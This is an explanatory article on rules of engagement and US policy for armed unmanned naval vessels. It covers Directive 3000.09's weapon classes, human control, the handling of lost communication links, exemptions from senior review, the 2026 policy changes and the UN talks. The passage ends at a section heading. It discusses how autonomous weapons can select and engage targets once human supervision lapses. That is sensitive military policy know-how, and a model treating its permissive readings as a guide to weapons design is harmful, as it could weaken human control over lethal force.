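# Rules of engagement for armed autonomous naval vessels

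## What rules of engagement are and how an unmanned vessel comes to fire

An unmanned surface vessel (USV) is a boat or ship with no crew aboard, steered remotely by a person or by software. Rules of engagement (ROE) are a state's orders to its own forces on when, where, against whom and how they may use force. Navies have long written ROE for warships with a captain aboard. Several navies now also put guns, missiles or explosive charges on USVs. The people responsible for those weapons work from another ship or a headquarters ashore, or plan the mission hours before the vessel reaches its target.

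In July 2026, three American USVs struck the Iranian naval base at Bandar Abbas. U.S. Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, called the strike the first American use of sea drones in combat, according to Defense News' *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (2026). Central Command released video of the strike, but no published rule states when an armed USV may fire or who must approve the shot. The subject is hard to discuss partly because "the rules" can refer to any of five kinds of document, written by different people for different purposes.

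### Five kinds of document

The law of armed conflict is the broadest set of rules. States make it through treaties such as the Geneva Conventions and through long-standing practice, and all of it is public. The *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994), an expert restatement of the law from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, states that it binds every party to a conflict at sea "from the moment armed force is used". The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), written by four serving or retired officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States, notes that it binds individuals as well as nations.

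ROE are separate from that law, and the Geneva Conventions do not mention them, according to the textbook chapter *Rules of Engagement*. A government and its commanders issue ROE only to their own forces. In the United States, the Secretary of Defense approves the standing rules of engagement (SROE), the permanent set that applies unless a mission's own rules add to or restrict it. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, then issues them, and commanders at every level write rules for their own missions within the limits their seniors have set. The copy of the SROE that the Department of Defense (2023) released under the Freedom of Information Act describes this chain. Cole and colleagues note that some countries' armed forces treat ROE as guidance and others treat them as lawful commands. ROE cannot permit anything the law forbids, but they can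 be stricter than the law, for instance by setting a lower ceiling on expected civilian harm or by withholding a particular weapon.

According to the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a US Army reference for military lawyers, one purpose of ROE is to keep a commander's actions in line with national policy, particularly when the commander may be unable to reach higher authority. This presumes a commander on the scene. But a USV has no one aboard, and when it loses its link, the person who knows the ROE can no longer communicate with it.

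Weapons policy applies much earlier and governs what a military may develop and field, and what human control the design must allow. A defence ministry issues it to its own organisation and often publishes it. The main American text on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09 of January 2023, appears on the Department of Defense's public list, *Other Official Documents Related to the Law of War*. A weapon can satisfy the directive and still have no permission to fire on a given day, because that permission comes from the ROE.

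Doctrine is approved guidance on how forces fight, not a law or an order to fire. Officers normally follow it but depart from it when circumstances give them a reason. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs is responsible for American joint doctrine, and each service also writes its own. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's unclassified *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025) sets out the procedure for joint doctrine. Much doctrine is public. *The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022), a U.S. Navy publication, is marked for unlimited release, though tactical manuals often stay restricted.

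A concept of operations, the narrowest of the five, describes how a navy means to use one system, who will run it and for what missions. The command or programme office bringing the system into service usually writes it. It binds nobody until a commander turns it into orders, and navies tend to publish summaries at most. For a USV, one would expect it to cover how many boats one operator supervises and what a boat does when its link fails. Much of that would fall outside the ROE, since Cole and colleagues exclude mission tasking and tactical instructions from them. Unmanned systems need new operational concepts and also raise questions about their legal status, according to *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*, a commentary from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at West Point.

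### Secret rules, missing rules and general rules

Governments keep ROE secret more consistently than any of these other documents. The SROE are classified SECRET, so the *Operational Law Handbook* contains only extracts, with a warning that they are no substitute for the full document. The 2023 release went to John Greenewald, who runs an online archive of government documents, and the Department of Defense withheld parts of its 140 pages under the exemption for classified information on military plans, weapons, systems or operations. The main text on self-defence was already unclassified, because American officers use it when they work out common rules with allies. Much less of the part on maritime operations is visible. It introduces a list of actions that might demonstrate hostile intent at sea, but almost all of the list is missing except the opening words of an item about missile-capable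 aircraft.

The full list of rules is secret because an enemy who had it would know how close a boat could come, and what it could do, before an American ship opened fire. If one of the rules required a USV to hold fire after losing its link, the enemy would also know that it could keep the vessel from firing by jamming that link.

The handbook by Cole and colleagues, like the *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook*, is a public guide for people who draft ROE. They wrote it to get around classification, because officers from different countries arrived at courses knowing either little about ROE or only a national set they could not discuss. They found that almost all the handbook's reviewers still thought real ROE must stay classified. A model rule in such a guide does not bind any ship until a government adopts it.

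Calling the rules for armed USVs "undefined" can mean that no rule exists, that a rule exists but is secret, or that a general rule applies without naming USVs. Outsiders cannot tell an absent rule from a secret one, so a search of public documents cannot by itself establish that a navy has no rule.

If the rules really don't mention USVs, the effect depends on the rulebook. The SROE are permissive by design. Commanders "may use any lawful weapon or tactic available" to accomplish the mission, unless it needs approval from the Secretary of Defense or a combatant commander (the officer in charge of a region or function), or a supplemental measure restricts it. Supplemental measures are add-on rules that tailor the SROE to an operation. An American commander overseas who found nothing about USVs in the rules would therefore not have to wait for a USV rule.

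The same 2005 instruction also contains standing rules for the use of force, which cover routine security duties in US territory and territorial seas. Unlike the rules of engagement, these require the Secretary's approval for any specific weapon or tactic they do not already approve. If neither set of rules mentions armed USVs, a commander could use one in the Persian Gulf on existing authority but would need the Secretary's approval to use one to guard a naval pier in Virginia.

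General rules also cover more than their wording might suggest. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law restates the principle that, in cases covered by neither the *San Remo Manual* nor any treaty, custom, humanity and the public conscience still protect civilians and combatants. The law therefore applies to a new type of vessel even if nobody foresaw it. The model rules in the Sanremo handbook have headings for submarine contacts, naval mines, boardings and piracy, but none for unmanned vessels. Even so, the headings for warning shots, disabling fire and the identification of targets would fit a USV's gun about as well as a frigate's. The American rules drafted in 2005 did address unmanned craft as targets, since one factor commanders were to weigh before firing at an airborne object was whether it was an unmanned aerial vehicle. General rules do not settle who makes the judgments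 they assign to a commander when the vessel has no commander aboard.

ROE could in principle regulate human control over AI systems. CISAC's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence*, a post from a security research centre at Stanford University, proposes using them this way. It argues that ROE suit the task because they are concrete and flexible, whereas international law gives no specific guidance on military AI. That seems right, but it is not evidence that any navy's ROE do this. One drawback is that if a navy put its limits on autonomy into classified rules, outsiders could not check them.

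### What the armed vessels are

The simplest armed USV is the one-way attack vessel, which carries an explosive charge and is destroyed when it hits its target. The Corsair, made by the Texas company Saronic, was used this way in the strike at Bandar Abbas. It is 24 feet long, reaches 35 knots, and can carry 1,000 pounds over more than 1,000 nautical miles, Defense News reported. Houthi forces in Yemen and then Ukraine developed the tactic before the United States adopted it, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Forces Use Unmanned Bomb Boat to Attack Iranian Shipyard* (2026). The Corsair also has uses other than attack. A month before the strike, one picked two American helicopter crew members out of the water near the Strait of Hormuz.

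Other small USVs carry guns or missiles and return afterwards. Turkey's ULAQ has mounts for four light guided rockets and two anti-tank missiles, and its operators can control it from a vehicle, a headquarters or a ship. India is buying boats with a 12.7 mm machine gun. A one-way boat can only strike or turn away, but a boat like these can shadow another vessel, fire a warning shot, wait, and fire again or leave, so it needs rules for all of those choices.

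Large vessels with missile launchers are the third type. The US Navy has selected seven contractors to go forward in its Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel programme, which will produce a far larger combatant than the Corsair for use on the open ocean, The Maritime Executive reported. Saronic's range already extends to the 180-foot Marauder, according to gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Sea Drones Make Combat Debut in Operations Near Hormuz* (2026). Anti-ship and land-attack missiles can reach well past the horizon, so a large USV may fire at a target its own sensors have never detected. In such cases, an aircraft or another ship finds the target, and the USV carries and launches the missiles.

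### One engagement from detection to assessment

In a hypothetical case, a gun-armed USV is escorting a tanker through a strait during a period of tension, with an operator at a console ashore. A small boat leaves the coast and heads for the tanker.

Detection comes first. The USV's radar picks up an echo that stands out from the waves, or its camera registers a moving shape. Software does this routinely, and no person needs to be involved unless rough seas cause many false alarms.

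Tracking means linking successive echoes to a single object, then calculating its course, its speed and how close it will pass. This is also ordinary computation, of a kind that crewed warships have automated for decades.

Identification is harder. Software can compare the boat's shape, radar signature and any identification signal it transmits with stored examples, and return a label such as "small fast boat" with a degree of confidence. The boat's appearance may not show whose it is, because fishermen, smugglers and naval militias can use much the same hulls. An operator may at this point look at the video, query the boat by radio or ask for an aircraft to take a closer look.

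Somebody or something must then decide whether the target is lawful and whether the ROE permit fire at it now, two questions that people often confuse. American rules permit fire on two main grounds. If the proper authority has declared a force hostile, US units may attack its members because they belong to it. The *Operational Law Handbook* describes this as a basis for engagement that "shifts from conduct to status". Without such a declaration, a unit acting in self-defence must be responding to behaviour that amounts to a hostile act or shows hostile intent. The distinction matters greatly for automation because matching an object to a declared class resembles what image-recognition software already does, while working out what the people in an approaching boat intend is a different kind of task. The stronger argument for keeping a person at this step rests on the difficulty of judging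 intent.

Firing is again mostly mechanical. Software aims the gun, correcting for range and for the motion of both boats, and either an operator or the software can fire it. For a one-way attack vessel, firing is the final run into the target, which an operator can call off until shortly before impact as long as the link holds.

The last step is to assess whether the shots hit, whether the threat is over, and whether there are people in the water. This assessment informs the decision about firing again. A gunboat's camera can show some of this to its operator, but a one-way vessel destroys its own camera, so another sensor is needed. The Maritime Executive noted that the video of the Bandar Abbas strike ends without any damage assessment.

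The common terms for human control describe a person's role in this sequence. With a *human in the loop*, software may detect and track a target, suggest its identity and aim the weapon, but the weapon fires only at targets a person has selected or approved. With a *human on the loop*, the weapon can select and engage targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a *human out of the loop*, the weapon selects and engages targets, and no person can intervene in time.

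An operator on the loop may have little time to intervene. A boat at 35 knots covers about 18 metres a second, so if the USV's sensors identify it two kilometres away, it arrives in a little under two minutes. In that time the operator has to notice the alert, understand the picture, perhaps consult a superior, and get a command back over the link. A person supervising one USV might manage. Someone supervising ten, with three alerts at once, might in practice be out of the loop, even if the concept of operations describes them as on it. Jamming can also take the operator out of the loop, without any change to the software, if the vessel's settings allow it to go on engaging after it loses its link.

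One-way attacks also make the terms harder to apply. The Corsair can run autonomously or under remote supervision, gCaptain reported. Suppose a planner picks a pier as the target, launches the boat, and the link drops an hour later. The boat still fits the definition of a human in the loop because a person selected the target, although nobody can now see whether a ferry has tied up there. If the target is a moving ship, it is less clear who selected it, because software has to find the ship again at the end of the run and may pick a different one. Official definitions of autonomy in weapons depend on who selected the target.

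## Policy documents on how governments classify human control

The most detailed public definitions are in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a version from November 2012. The directive covers weapons from design and testing through to use by commanders. It applies to armed platforms, both remotely operated and crewed, so it covers a USV only once the vessel is armed. It excludes mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator manually guides to the target. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon under the directive must also follow the law of war and the applicable ROE.

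### Three classes of weapon system

A semi-autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Software may find and track possible targets, point them out, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer the weapon during its final approach, as long as the operator still decides which targets to engage.

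Under American policy, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets after activation without further action by an operator. This category includes operator-supervised systems, which are designed to let an operator step in and stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A gun that picks its own targets is therefore an autonomous weapon system even when a sailor is watching and ready to stop it.

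The 2012 directive used the term "specific target group" without defining it. The 2023 version defines it as a discrete group, such as a particular flotilla of enemy vessels, and excludes general classes and types of target. In *Noteworthy*, a clause-by-clause commentary, Scharre (2023) calls this the most significant clarification in the new text. He led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive.

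Suppose an operator sends a USV against four missile boats that have just left a known harbour. The weapon is semi-autonomous because the operator has selected a specific target group, even if software decides which of the four boats to hit. If the operator instead orders it to attack any missile boat of that model in a given area, the weapon is autonomous, because the operator has named only a type and software selects the targets. The definition sets no limit on how old a selection may be, so it gives little guidance if the four boats scatter among other traffic an hour later.

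### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Every class of weapon must be designed so that the people in charge of it can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. The phrase dates from 2012, and Scharre describes it as a centrepiece of the American position in talks at the United Nations.

The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls the term flexible because the right level of judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. According to the briefing, human judgement requires people to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it manually by steering it or pressing a trigger.

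For a USV, an officer could therefore exercise this judgement before releasing the boat, by setting the type of target, the area and the hours of operation. That involves some human judgement, and the directive doesn't set a minimum amount that would make it insufficient.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the standard open. A gun defending a ship against a dozen missiles has seconds to act, while a boat searching for targets near a fishing fleet may have hours, so a single fixed rule would probably be too strict for the gun or too loose for the boat. But with an open standard, outsiders cannot tell when a programme has failed to meet it. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. Many campaigners want a rule of "meaningful human control" instead, though that phrase would also need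 a definition.

One of the directive's firmer requirements is that a weapon must complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. The geographic limit, added in 2023, is a real constraint on a boat that can travel a thousand nautical miles. Scharre reads the paragraph as ruling out autonomous weapons with no bounds in time or space.

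The services must also certify that operators have trained to use the weapon under the applicable or reasonably expected ROE. This bears on the claim that the rules for armed USVs are undefined, because if the services followed the directive for the boats that struck Bandar Abbas, the operators trained under some ROE, whether or not those ROE mentioned unmanned vessels.

### Testing and senior review

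The services must test the hardware and software of every weapon under the directive, then try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. This applies however a service buys the weapon, so even a boat bought quickly as a prototype must be tested. After the first operational tests, the services must test further changes to make sure that an update has not weakened a safety feature. They must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for more testing.

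The 2023 text lowered the standard of proof. Scharre points out that the 2012 text required these measures to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the 2023 text requires "sufficient confidence" that they will. It also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission. It lists communications degradation, jamming and spoofing among the causes of failure. A navy should expect all three when it sends a USV against a capable enemy.

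Autonomous weapons need further approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second.

Before development, these officials check that the design allows for human judgement, keeps engagements within the intended time and area, and takes account of the risk to people and objects that are not targets. They also need test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they look for a completed legal review and evidence that the training, controls and protections against interference work in practice. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, mission, targets or operating environment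 requires a new review. A USV approved for the open ocean would probably need one before operating in a crowded strait.

Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against time-critical or saturation attacks, and that engage only materiel (equipment, not people)
- supervised autonomous weapons that engage materiel to defend unmanned vehicles or vessels
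- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Scharre reads the 2012 wording as requiring the three reviewing officials to request a waiver together, whereas any one of them can now request it. The 2012 version also did not allow legal review to be waived. The 2023 waiver clause does not include that exception, but a separate paragraph still requires the services to conduct legal reviews of these weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, a law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

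The Pentagon's directive can require senior review of a weapon without banning it. Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon office that handled the 2023 update, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

Part of the policy framework behind the directive is also incomplete. AI in weapons must be consistent with the department's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a 2022 plan. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts remained incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The office in charge had filled three of its ten posts. An AI-equipped USV may therefore have to comply with a plan that the department has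 not finished carrying out.

### What a weapon may do after it loses its link

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required semi-autonomous weapons aboard unmanned platforms to be designed for "degraded or lost communications". If the link failed, the weapon was not allowed to select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 version does not repeat this rule and has no other clause devoted to lost links.

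Even with the deletion, a boat whose software starts selecting targets when it loses contact needs senior approval, unless one of the exemptions for supervised or non-lethal weapons covers it. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if it has no autonomous mode, and this boat has one. The 2012 directive had much the same effect, since senior officials could approve weapons that fell outside its rules. But designers now have to work out the rule from a definition and an exemption, whereas the 2012 directive stated it in one sentence.

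Neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version requires a boat to hold fire when it loses contact. The 2012 rule barred new targets but allowed the weapon to finish attacking a target that an operator had already selected, and the 2023 text does not remove that permission. A one-way attack vessel on its way to a pier can therefore continue after the link drops. The limits on time and area still apply, and they are stricter in practice than with a live link, because a boat that cannot complete its attack within them cannot get more operator input and has to break off.

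The directive allows a boat that has lost its link to wait, return home or disarm itself. Its designers, concept of operations and ROE determine which it should do.

### The exemption for weapons that defend unmanned vessels

The exemption for defending unmanned vessels was also new in 2023. It covers operator-supervised autonomous weapons that engage "materiel targets for defending operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels". The Navy can therefore use ordinary approval channels to field a USV with a gun that selects and fires on objects threatening the vessel, as long as an operator can intervene. The 2012 text required senior approval for the same gun because its exemption for supervised weapons covered only manned bases and manned platforms.

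Scharre noticed that the new clause on unmanned vessels lacks a limit found in the one for crewed ships, which exempts supervised weapons that protect people only for "local defense" against time-critical or saturation attacks. Read literally, the new exemption could cover a USV's weapon that engages a distant threat when there is plenty of time to respond. The word "defending" arguably implies something narrower, but the directive does not define it.

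The restriction to materiel also protects people less than it seems to. Scharre lists aircraft, vehicles, rockets and missiles as examples of objects that a supervised weapon may target, and aircraft and vehicles often carry people. A speedboat with three men aboard would seem to be a permitted target, because the weapon selects the boat and not the men.

In the earlier example of a USV escorting a tanker, the applicable clause depends on what the gun is protecting. If a small boat attacks the USV, the clause without the local-defence limit applies. If the boat heads for the tanker, which has a crew, the gun is defending people and the stricter clause fits more naturally. The sensors may not show which vessel the boat is heading for until late in its approach. A cautious programme office would design for the stricter clause in both cases, though the directive does not require this.

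Supervision is the weakest part of the arrangement. The older exemption was based on the assumption that people were at the same place as the weapon. Scharre explains that this gave them physical control, including the ability to shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. On a USV, the stop command has to travel over a radio link that an enemy can jam. The directive does not state whether the weapon must then cease firing to keep its exemption, but the better reading is that it must. A supervised weapon must be designed to let operators end engagements even during a weapon system failure, and the directive lists jamming as a cause of failure. A gun that kept choosing targets after its operator lost contact would therefore not meet the definition of a supervised weapon.

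The exemption removes only the senior review. Testing, legal review, human judgement and ROE still apply, and the 2023 text calls for a written record of why a weapon qualifies.

### Why the loop terms do not fit

The 2023 directive does not use the phrases "in the loop" or "on the loop". The Congressional Research Service matches semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop, supervised autonomous weapons with a human on the loop, and fully autonomous weapons with a human out of the loop. This match is useful but only approximate, because the directive classifies a weapon by what its design lets it do, while the loop terms describe what a person can do during an engagement.

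A "fire and forget" missile is classed as semi-autonomous because an operator selects the target before launch. Semi-autonomous weapons are usually described as having a human in the loop, but this missile may be impossible to stop after launch. An operator on the loop might prevent more mistakes, because they can halt an engagement in progress. However, a supervised boat stays in that class even when its operator has too many boats to watch.

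The directive does not require a human in the loop, though officials have sometimes said that it does. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, an Army officer who worked on defences against drones, described existing policy as requiring a person in the loop. He may have been describing normal practice accurately, but the directive then in force already allowed supervised weapons to select targets for local defence and senior officials to approve more autonomous weapons.

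Three armed USVs show how the classes work:

| Vessel | Who selects the target | Class in the directive | Usual loop term | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun boat that an operator fires remotely | The operator, before each engagement | Semi-autonomous | In the loop | Not needed if the gun has no autonomous mode |
| One-way attack boat sent at a chosen building | A planner or operator, before launch | Semi-autonomous | In the loop, even if nobody can recall the boat | Not needed if the boat cannot switch to another target by itself |
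| USV that shoots down incoming missiles under supervision | Software | Operator-supervised autonomous | On the loop | Not needed for defending unmanned vessels, or for local defence of crewed ships against time-critical or saturation attacks |

The gun boat is the simplest case as long as its software stays the same. If an update let the gun fire at approaching boats without waiting for the operator, the Navy would have to show that this new autonomous mode fits one of the exemptions or send it for senior review.

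The one-way boat can use software to steer itself into the building and still be semi-autonomous. If an operator steers it by video the whole way, it might fall outside the directive, because it then resembles a manually guided munition. But the directive covers remotely operated armed platforms, and it gives no test for distinguishing a boat that carries a munition from a boat that is one. That classification would determine whether the directive's testing and training requirements apply. It would not change the need for senior review, since a semi-autonomous boat is exempt anyway.

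The missile-defence case is the only one of the three in which software selects targets, and even it does not require senior review. A USV would need that review if, for example, it hunted for enemy ships by type or defended itself without a supervisor. Many armed USVs could therefore enter service without the review that news reports often treat as the main safeguard.

### The unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026

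In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to fire at. It did not announce the change. Bloomberg News reviewed the revised document, and a report carried by NDTV in June gave the first public account of it. The document is unclassified, but the latest public edition dates from 2018.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current systems as having a human in the loop, meaning that a person initiates actions. It forecasts a move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which is close to the usual meaning of a human on the loop. It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Other passages, however, warn against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and call for unambiguous ethical guidelines,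 which the document does not supply. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war and the ROE, whatever automated tools they use.

A Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets. This is consistent with the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the chapter is about the future. It is harder to reconcile with Directive 3000.09, which exempts some weapons from senior review so that they can select targets under supervision. Scharre cites the Navy's Aegis combat system as an existing weapon with modes of varying autonomy. The official may have meant only newer AI tools, or may not have counted automatic defence among "critical operational decisions".

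The new chapter shows what planners expect to need, and it weakens any assumption that the United States has a settled commitment to keeping a human in the loop. The published account of the chapter does not mention unmanned vessels.

### NSPM-11 and the directive that was due in September

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in the military and intelligence agencies. It gave the Secretary of War, the administration's current title for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon must also review the directive every year from then on.

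The memorandum does not specify what the update should change, and it gives no instruction on lost links, the exemption for defending unmanned vessels or the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The update must respect the chain of command and fit a general policy of faster AI adoption, which requires systems to be reliable and controllable. Controllability is defined as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Having a person on the loop would meet that definition, and so might having someone review the results afterwards and correct the software.

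The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) suggested that the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. Within a week, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

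By 2 December 2026, about three months after the deadline, no credible report had surfaced that the Pentagon had issued the update. The 2023 text may no longer be in force, however, because the department could have reissued the directive without attracting press coverage. A law for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change, but the notice need not be public. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex within the same 90 days, so some of the new policy may stay secret even after a new directive appears. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* reported that the department announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September.

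The directive has also become more important as a limit on the military's use of commercial AI. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against it. If suppliers cannot impose such limits by contract, the limits must come from law, ROE and department policy.

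Ordinary approvals are getting faster too, at least for weapons that shoot down drones. Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September that asks for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of reviewers receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He later issued a corrected copy, so these details may have changed (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The department said that the memo did not change existing rules on using counter-drone weapons in operations. The memo could still affect USVs, because a supervised gun that protects an unmanned boat from drones does not go through senior review and gets most of its scrutiny from the ordinary approvals that the memo shortens.

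### The talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. In 2017 they moved the discussions from informal meetings to a Group of Governmental Experts. The group has considered proposals for political declarations and for regulation. It works by consensus, so any determined opponent can block a result.

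The Congressional Research Service reported that, as of March 2026, there was no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The American classes therefore bind only American forces. Another navy could operate the same boat with the same software and call it remotely controlled, or count a planner's choice of sea area as human control. Two governments' claims that a human remains in control cannot be compared until each explains what the human does.

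About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a preemptive ban on autonomous weapons. They question who would answer for an unlawful attack and whether such weapons could tell civilians from combatants or weigh civilian harm against military advantage. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has also called for a ban. The United States does not support one, and argued in a 2018 paper that automated identification and targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. The two sides are partly talking about different situations. The American argument is strongest for a weapon aimed at a distinctive military object, such as an incoming missile, and weakest for one aimed at a small boat whose status depends on what the people aboard intend.

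The United States has put more effort into voluntary commitments. In November 2023 the State Department issued a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and 58 states had endorsed it a year later.

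## Published firing rules and where they stop

A vessel's permission to fire comes from the rules of engagement (ROE). The fullest public set is still the US Standing Rules of Engagement (SROE), Instruction 3121.01B of 13 June 2005. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* treated that version as current, and the Department of Defense released the same version in 2023. No replacement has become public, but the instruction is mostly secret, so the Joint Staff could replace it without announcing it.

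Six pages of the instruction, known as Enclosure A, are unclassified. They define the terms used to decide whether an American ship may open fire in self-defence. The rules were evidently written for crewed units, so applying each one to an uncrewed boat takes some interpretation.

### When an American commander may fire in self-defence

An American unit commander always has the right and the obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. This includes defending other American forces nearby, and no international agreement may limit it. Sailors also have a right of individual self-defence, but a commander can restrict it while they are acting as part of a unit.

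A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other designated people or property. Force that directly hinders American forces in their mission or duties also counts. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of these, or the threat of force to hinder the mission. According to the instruction, imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", so a commander may act before an attack is about to begin.

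If time and circumstances permit, the commander should first warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw. The rules treat force as necessary only while the hostile act or show of hostile intent continues. American forces may pursue an attacker who keeps attacking, but not one who has given up. Proportionality means using enough force to respond decisively, which may be more violent than the attack, but no more than is required in nature, duration or scope.

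An operator at a console can follow all of these rules while the link works. Software alone would have difficulty with some of them, because ceasing fire at the right moment requires detecting that a boat has turned away or that its crew have raised their hands. A one-way attack vessel is poorly suited to self-defence under either kind of control, because it can only strike or turn away.

The rules also depend on whose ship is under attack. If the tanker that the USV escorts in the earlier example is American, defending it can count as national self-defence, which covers American people, property and commercial assets in certain circumstances. The Department of Defense withheld the paragraph that sets out who may authorise this. If the tanker is foreign, only the President or the Secretary of Defense may authorise force to protect it. Piracy is an exception, because the right of self-defence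 then extends to the ship receiving help. The operator therefore has to know the tanker's status as well as the approaching boat's intentions. If the USV lost its link, it would have only whatever list of protected ships its operators had loaded before it left.

### Forces declared hostile and supplemental measures

The proper authority can declare any civilian, paramilitary or military force, or terrorists, hostile. American units can then fire without waiting for a hostile act or hostile intent. Against a declared navy, a USV would mainly have to recognise its ships, but against a declared militia that uses fishing boats, it would have to work out who was aboard. The law of armed conflict still protects anyone who surrenders, and a camera may easily miss a surrender at night.

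Supplemental measures, the rules added for a particular mission, are numbered according to who may approve them. Measures 001 to 099 need approval from the Secretary of Defense. Combatant commanders can approve measures 100 to 199, and subordinate commanders can approve those from 200 up, unless a superior withholds the authority. A commander who wants a measure that only a superior can approve sends a formal request up the chain of command.

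The released copy conceals what nearly all the measures permit. It does include sample messages about a fictional border conflict. One requires American forces to keep "Orange" combatants under visual surveillance and warn off intruders, using all means short of armed force. A USV with a camera and a loudspeaker could do most of that.

The list has many unused numbers, so the Joint Staff could add a measure about USVs without rewriting the instruction. A fleet commander could also restrict USVs locally, for instance by ordering every armed one to hold fire after it loses its link. Commanders must notify the Secretary of any restriction they place on rules the Secretary has approved, so such an order might well leave a record in Washington. If an engineer built the same restriction into the software, there might be no such record, because nobody would have issued an order.

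### Public handbooks and what other countries disclose

The ROE handbook by Cole and colleagues lists model rules in numbered series. Series 11 covers unit self-defence, series 12 the protection of others, series 40 the protection of property, and series 41 property that is vital or essential to the mission. The drafters included several options for many rules, some of which contradict each other, and left each government to choose. The *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* is meant for uses including real operations, training, exercises and war games.

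Separating the defence of people from the defence of property is useful for USVs, because countries treat the two differently. Cole and colleagues note that some national laws limit when deadly force may be used to protect property. They also found that some countries do not regulate self-defence through ROE, and that others use "hostile act" and "hostile intent" as tests for using force to carry out a mission rather than in self-defence. Two allied USVs on the same patrol, with identical guns and the same boat approaching, could therefore operate under different permissions.

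NATO restricts its ROE manual, MC 362/1, to member and partner countries. Britain discloses little more. John Healey, as Defence Secretary, announced a change to the Royal Navy's ROE so that its ships could monitor and track Russian warships differently, according to Forces News' *Turning the tide*. The announcement followed a 30% rise in Russian naval activity over two years. It did not reveal what the British rules permit or whether they mention USVs.

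Unlike the United States, Australia allows its ROE to modify or cancel the right of unit self-defence. An article published by the Royal Australian Navy compares an army corporal and a frigate captain, each of whom has survived a first attack and faces a second. The corporal may shoot regardless of the ROE, because individual self-defence is an inherent right. The captain's right of unit self-defence depends on the ROE. If the ROE cancel that right for a USV, nobody is aboard whose individual right would still allow the vessel to fire.

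### Whether an empty vessel is a unit

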